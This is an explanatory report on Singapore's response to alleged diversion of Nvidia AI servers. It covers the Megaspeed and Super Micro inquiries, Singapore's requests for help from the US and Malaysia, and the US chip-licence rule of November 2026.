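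He asked whether the foreign ministry had known about the imbalance, whether helping transshipment was good or bad for Singapore's foreign policy, and whether the ministry had a formal way to review trade decisions. He also asked how the government would avoid a further downgrade by the US. The outgoing Biden administration had just put Singapore in the second tier of its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

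Balakrishnan replied that there was "nothing unusual or unbalanced" about the sales figures, given Singapore's role as a headquarters and shipping hub. He said Singapore would look into any concerns a trading partner raised, and pointed out that about 150 other countries were in the second tier. Tan added that the US had not told countries what they had to do to move up. Neither minister said whether the foreign ministry had a formal say in trade decisions.

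The ministers had the stronger argument about accounting, and Jamus Lim had largely conceded that point. Later events gave more support to his worry about the American reaction. The tier system never took effect, but in November 2026 the US began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries.

This is close to what US lawmakers had sought in a letter to the US national security adviser on 30 January 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) gives the full text. The committee's two leading members, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, used the 22% figure to support their call for strict licensing requirements for countries that would not crack down.

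In a statement two days later, the Singapore trade ministry did not mention the letter but responded to the question about the 22% by explaining that most of the goods went elsewhere. This did not address the lawmakers' concern. They had written in their letter that most of the shipments went to users outside Singapore, and this was what worried them.

Shanmugam had a better reply in March because he could point to serious charges and an investigation that Singapore had started itself. The prosecutions show that Singapore is willing to crack down, but the lawmakers wanted it to stop restricted chips from reaching China. Singapore has promised only to punish people who lie or otherwise break its laws in the process.

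The Trump administration has sounded more satisfied than the lawmakers. The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on export controls on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the new licence rule.

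## What did Singapore ask of the US and Malaysia, and what did it get?

Singapore asked the US for information about the companies that supplied the servers, and asked Malaysia where the servers went after arriving there. By late November 2026 the US had provided some but not all of what Singapore wanted, according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have said publicly what, if anything, Malaysia told the Singapore police.

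### What Singapore asked for and what it offered

At his press conference on 3 March 2025, Shanmugam said Singapore had asked the US for "information and documents" because the suppliers had links there. It had also asked Malaysia whether the servers had gone on to another country. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript, he said Singapore needed material from both countries to investigate and possibly to prosecute.

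Police needed foreign records to check whether statements made in Singapore were true. If a company told Singapore Customs that 50 servers were going to a data centre in Malaysia, its own invoices would probably match that statement even if it were false. To test the statement, police might take the serial numbers from the supplier's files in the US and look for them in Malaysian export records.

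In return, Shanmugam offered to support any US investigation if the servers contained items under US export controls. The joint briefings for companies in Singapore had already begun.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade ministry looked into the case in March 2025, Free Malaysia Today reported. A headline in The Star that year read "No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case", referring to the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's law on trade in sensitive goods. Even if the headline was right, that would not settle Singapore's question, because a shipment out of Malaysia could be lawful there and still show that somebody in Singapore had lied about its final destination.

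The matter also remained open in Malaysia. Malaysiakini later reported that police there had been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. Ang reports that on 13 November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs officials for re-exports. These checks followed a burst of news about Megaspeed and may concern different shipments. If they do cover the servers in the fraud case, the ministry still lacked an answer to Singapore's main question 20 months after Shanmugam asked it.

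### Singapore's account of the Megaspeed inquiry

On 12 November 2026, when Megaspeed was in the news around the world, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published a chronology of its dealings with the US. This was the Singapore government's first full public account of the American response.

On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed to check whether exported goods were where the buyer had said they would be. The ministry described the check as voluntary. Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, was present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport because she was not based in Singapore and they wanted her available for their own investigation.

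At a meeting on 7 July 2025, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which conducts prosecutions, told US authorities that Super Micro was giving the police only limited cooperation, and asked for help in getting more. From September 2025, the police repeated the request several times to the US Department of Justice and the FBI. The ministry said that Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

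The ministry complained specifically about US help with Super Micro. It did not say how the US had responded to requests about Dell, the other American supplier that Shanmugam named in March 2025. Some news reports make the complaint sound broader. For example, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) describes the ministry as saying that the US had given little help in the Megaspeed investigation.

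In February 2026, police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the possible inaccurate declarations, but assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

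The decision applies only to Huang. Singapore police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Huang therefore seems to have been the only one of the seven the police could question in person.

The ministry described the unmet requests to the US immediately before the finding on Huang, but it did not say that the case against her failed because the US did not help. The requests concerned Super Micro, and it is unclear how much the company's records would have revealed about her.

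Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and check its compliance with export controls. A reliable count would be useful evidence, although Megaspeed is paying for it. The company also says Huang left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

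### The dispute over Super Micro

Super Micro disputes the ministry's description. It told *Fortune* that it had voluntarily provided information and was "engaging with all requests from Singapore authorities to date" (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*). It also said that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

The two sides may be describing the same events. A company that replies to a request, asks what it covers and hands over a few documents has engaged with it, but the police can fairly call that limited. Super Micro said it had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials, but did not use that phrase about Singapore.

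The denial about Megaspeed resolves little, because the ministry said that companies under investigation had bought the servers but did not name Megaspeed as the buyer. One company could have bought servers from Super Micro and passed them to another, possibly without Super Micro's knowledge.

Super Micro has reason to hold back, even though it is an alleged victim in the fraud case and victims normally want to help the police. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other people over an alleged scheme to send about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027, while one of the other defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro says it was a victim of that scheme too. Its lawyers may not want it to give a foreign police force documents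 that could matter in an American trial.

That can only be part of the explanation, because Singapore first complained about Super Micro eight months before the US charges. In July 2026, Singapore brought more fraud charges over statements to Super Micro despite the lack of help. Prosecutors evidently had some evidence of what the accused told the company, though they may have had much less about where its servers went.

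### The American account

Four days after the Singapore statement, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published their own short history of the Megaspeed investigation. They said this was partly to correct inaccurate public reporting, but did not identify the reports.

According to the two departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and the on-site check followed that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

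| Subject | Singapore's account | US account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of its own inquiry | February 2025 | 2024 |
| Check of June 2025 | A "voluntary" check by BIS | An "enforcement action" by BIS with Singapore officers |
| Interview with Huang | Singapore police interviewed her | US agents interviewed her |
| When Singapore learnt of the US interest | At the check | Not mentioned |
| Requests about Super Micro | Made from July 2025, with limited results | Not mentioned |
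| State of the inquiry | Insufficient evidence against Huang, Megaspeed still under investigation | Criminal investigation of Megaspeed continuing |

The accounts agree that each country started its inquiry separately and that BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 with Singapore's knowledge. They differ only slightly about that visit. There could have been one joint interview or two separate ones, and a company can agree to a check that the inspectors regard as enforcement. Each government used the wording that suited it, since Singapore prefers not to be seen enforcing American law and the US departments were defending their record of catching smugglers.

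The timing is more awkward, because Commerce's inquiry was already open when Shanmugam asked the US for information, and Singapore says it didn't learn of the inquiry until almost four months later. The delay could be innocent, since Singapore may not have mentioned Megaspeed in its request, and investigators often keep quiet about a suspect so that nobody warns it.

Garekar asked the State Department, the FBI and the Justice Department about Singapore's complaint about Super Micro, and none of them confirmed or denied it. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the charges against Liaw. The simplest explanation is that the Justice Department did not want to share evidence from an ongoing criminal case, but it has not said so.

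Neither Singapore nor the US has said whether Singapore warned the US before letting Huang leave in February 2026, or whether the US had asked Singapore to keep her there. Singapore has not said whether it made formal requests for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one country obtains evidence from another for use in court, or only asked informally. It also has not described the "limited information" it received.

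The US did get help from Indonesia. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no graphics processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there.

### The indictment of March 2026

After the charges against Liaw and the two others, the MP Louis Chua asked whether the US had told the government of any involvement by people or companies in Singapore. Shanmugam replied on 8 April 2026 that the US "has not approached the Singapore Government" to share such information, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs.

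This is not strong evidence of poor cooperation. The US may have had nothing to share, since the front company in Southeast Asia may not have been in Singapore. But the case involved a co-founder of Super Micro, and by then Singapore had been asking for help with Super Micro for nine months. Even if no Singapore company was involved, the American evidence could have been useful to the Singapore police.

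### The US measures of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the same day as the joint statement, BIS filed a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. It took effect three days later. According to Tham, the US Commerce Department said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the licence requirement does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the US, though the exporter must report those sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor generally needs one. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

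The rule also covers remote use. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

The licence requirement lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examine a Singapore buyer before the servers ship. Previously, a supplier could generally rely on the buyer's own statement about the end user. A dishonest buyer could still lie in the paperwork, but it would now have to deceive BIS as well as the supplier.

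A week later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Suppliers need additional licences to sell American technology to listed companies, which BIS is likely to refuse. Two of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata, are also in Singapore, according to Wong. The listing is an administrative measure based on the risk of diversion, not a court finding against any of the companies.

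### How Singapore responded

Singapore's ministers were already talking to the US government when the rule came out. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, discussed Megaspeed with the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, during a visit on 12 and 13 November. Her ministry said they had discussed "the facts of the case" and would stay in contact, but gave no details. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November she said the two countries would keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Super Micro.

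The next day she met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. They agreed to work on practical arrangements that would let users in Singapore keep their access to advanced American technology. Singapore still wanted evidence from the US for its investigations, and now it also wanted chips for its data centres.

Lawrence Wong made his main offer that same day, 17 November, when he said the government could facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore if the Americans had concerns about how those companies were using advanced chips. He thought Singapore could manage the new rule's effect on transshipment, and was more concerned about chips for use within the country.

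Wong was more open about the problems a week later in Canberra. Asked whether the US had done enough to help Singapore's investigations, he said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." He said the two governments were still trying to find out who had ended up using the chips Megaspeed bought. On 27 November his deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said Singapore needed evidence from other countries before it could take "real action", according to Lim.

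On 1 December, Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised Singapore for its responsiveness to American security concerns and said the US wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

Helberg's praise is consistent with Singapore's complaint, because he was praising the help that Singapore gave the US, while the Ministry of Home Affairs had complained about the help that the US gave Singapore. He also spoke only for the State Department, and left questions about current investigations to Commerce and to Justice, the department that Singapore said it had asked repeatedly.

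### Do US checks change Singapore's policy?

Wong's offer mostly applies existing policy. Ministers had said since February 2025 that Singapore would not enforce American export controls but would help foreign investigators within the limits of its own law. Letting American inspectors look for chips in a Singapore data centre fits that policy because the Americans are still the ones enforcing their rules. BIS had already carried out a check at Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before Wong's offer.

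The "mechanism" Wong described in Canberra, under which America could do its own enforcement, might go further than the check at Megaspeed, which was a single visit to a company that agreed to it. A permanent arrangement would make such visits routine, and Singapore would have to decide what to do about a company that refused. If Singapore punished the company, it would be using its own penalties to back an American rule, which would be a real change of policy. Wong did not propose this in his November remarks.

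He may not need to, because most companies in Singapore now need a US licence to buy advanced chips, and BIS can refuse one to a company that will not let inspectors in. Singapore can keep saying that it does not enforce US export controls while American officials enforce them more often on its territory.

Checks in Singapore would also do little about the problem in the fraud case, where the servers had already left for Malaysia. Garekar reports that Helberg himself pointed out that inspectors can confirm a chip is in the right building without finding out who is using it remotely from another country.
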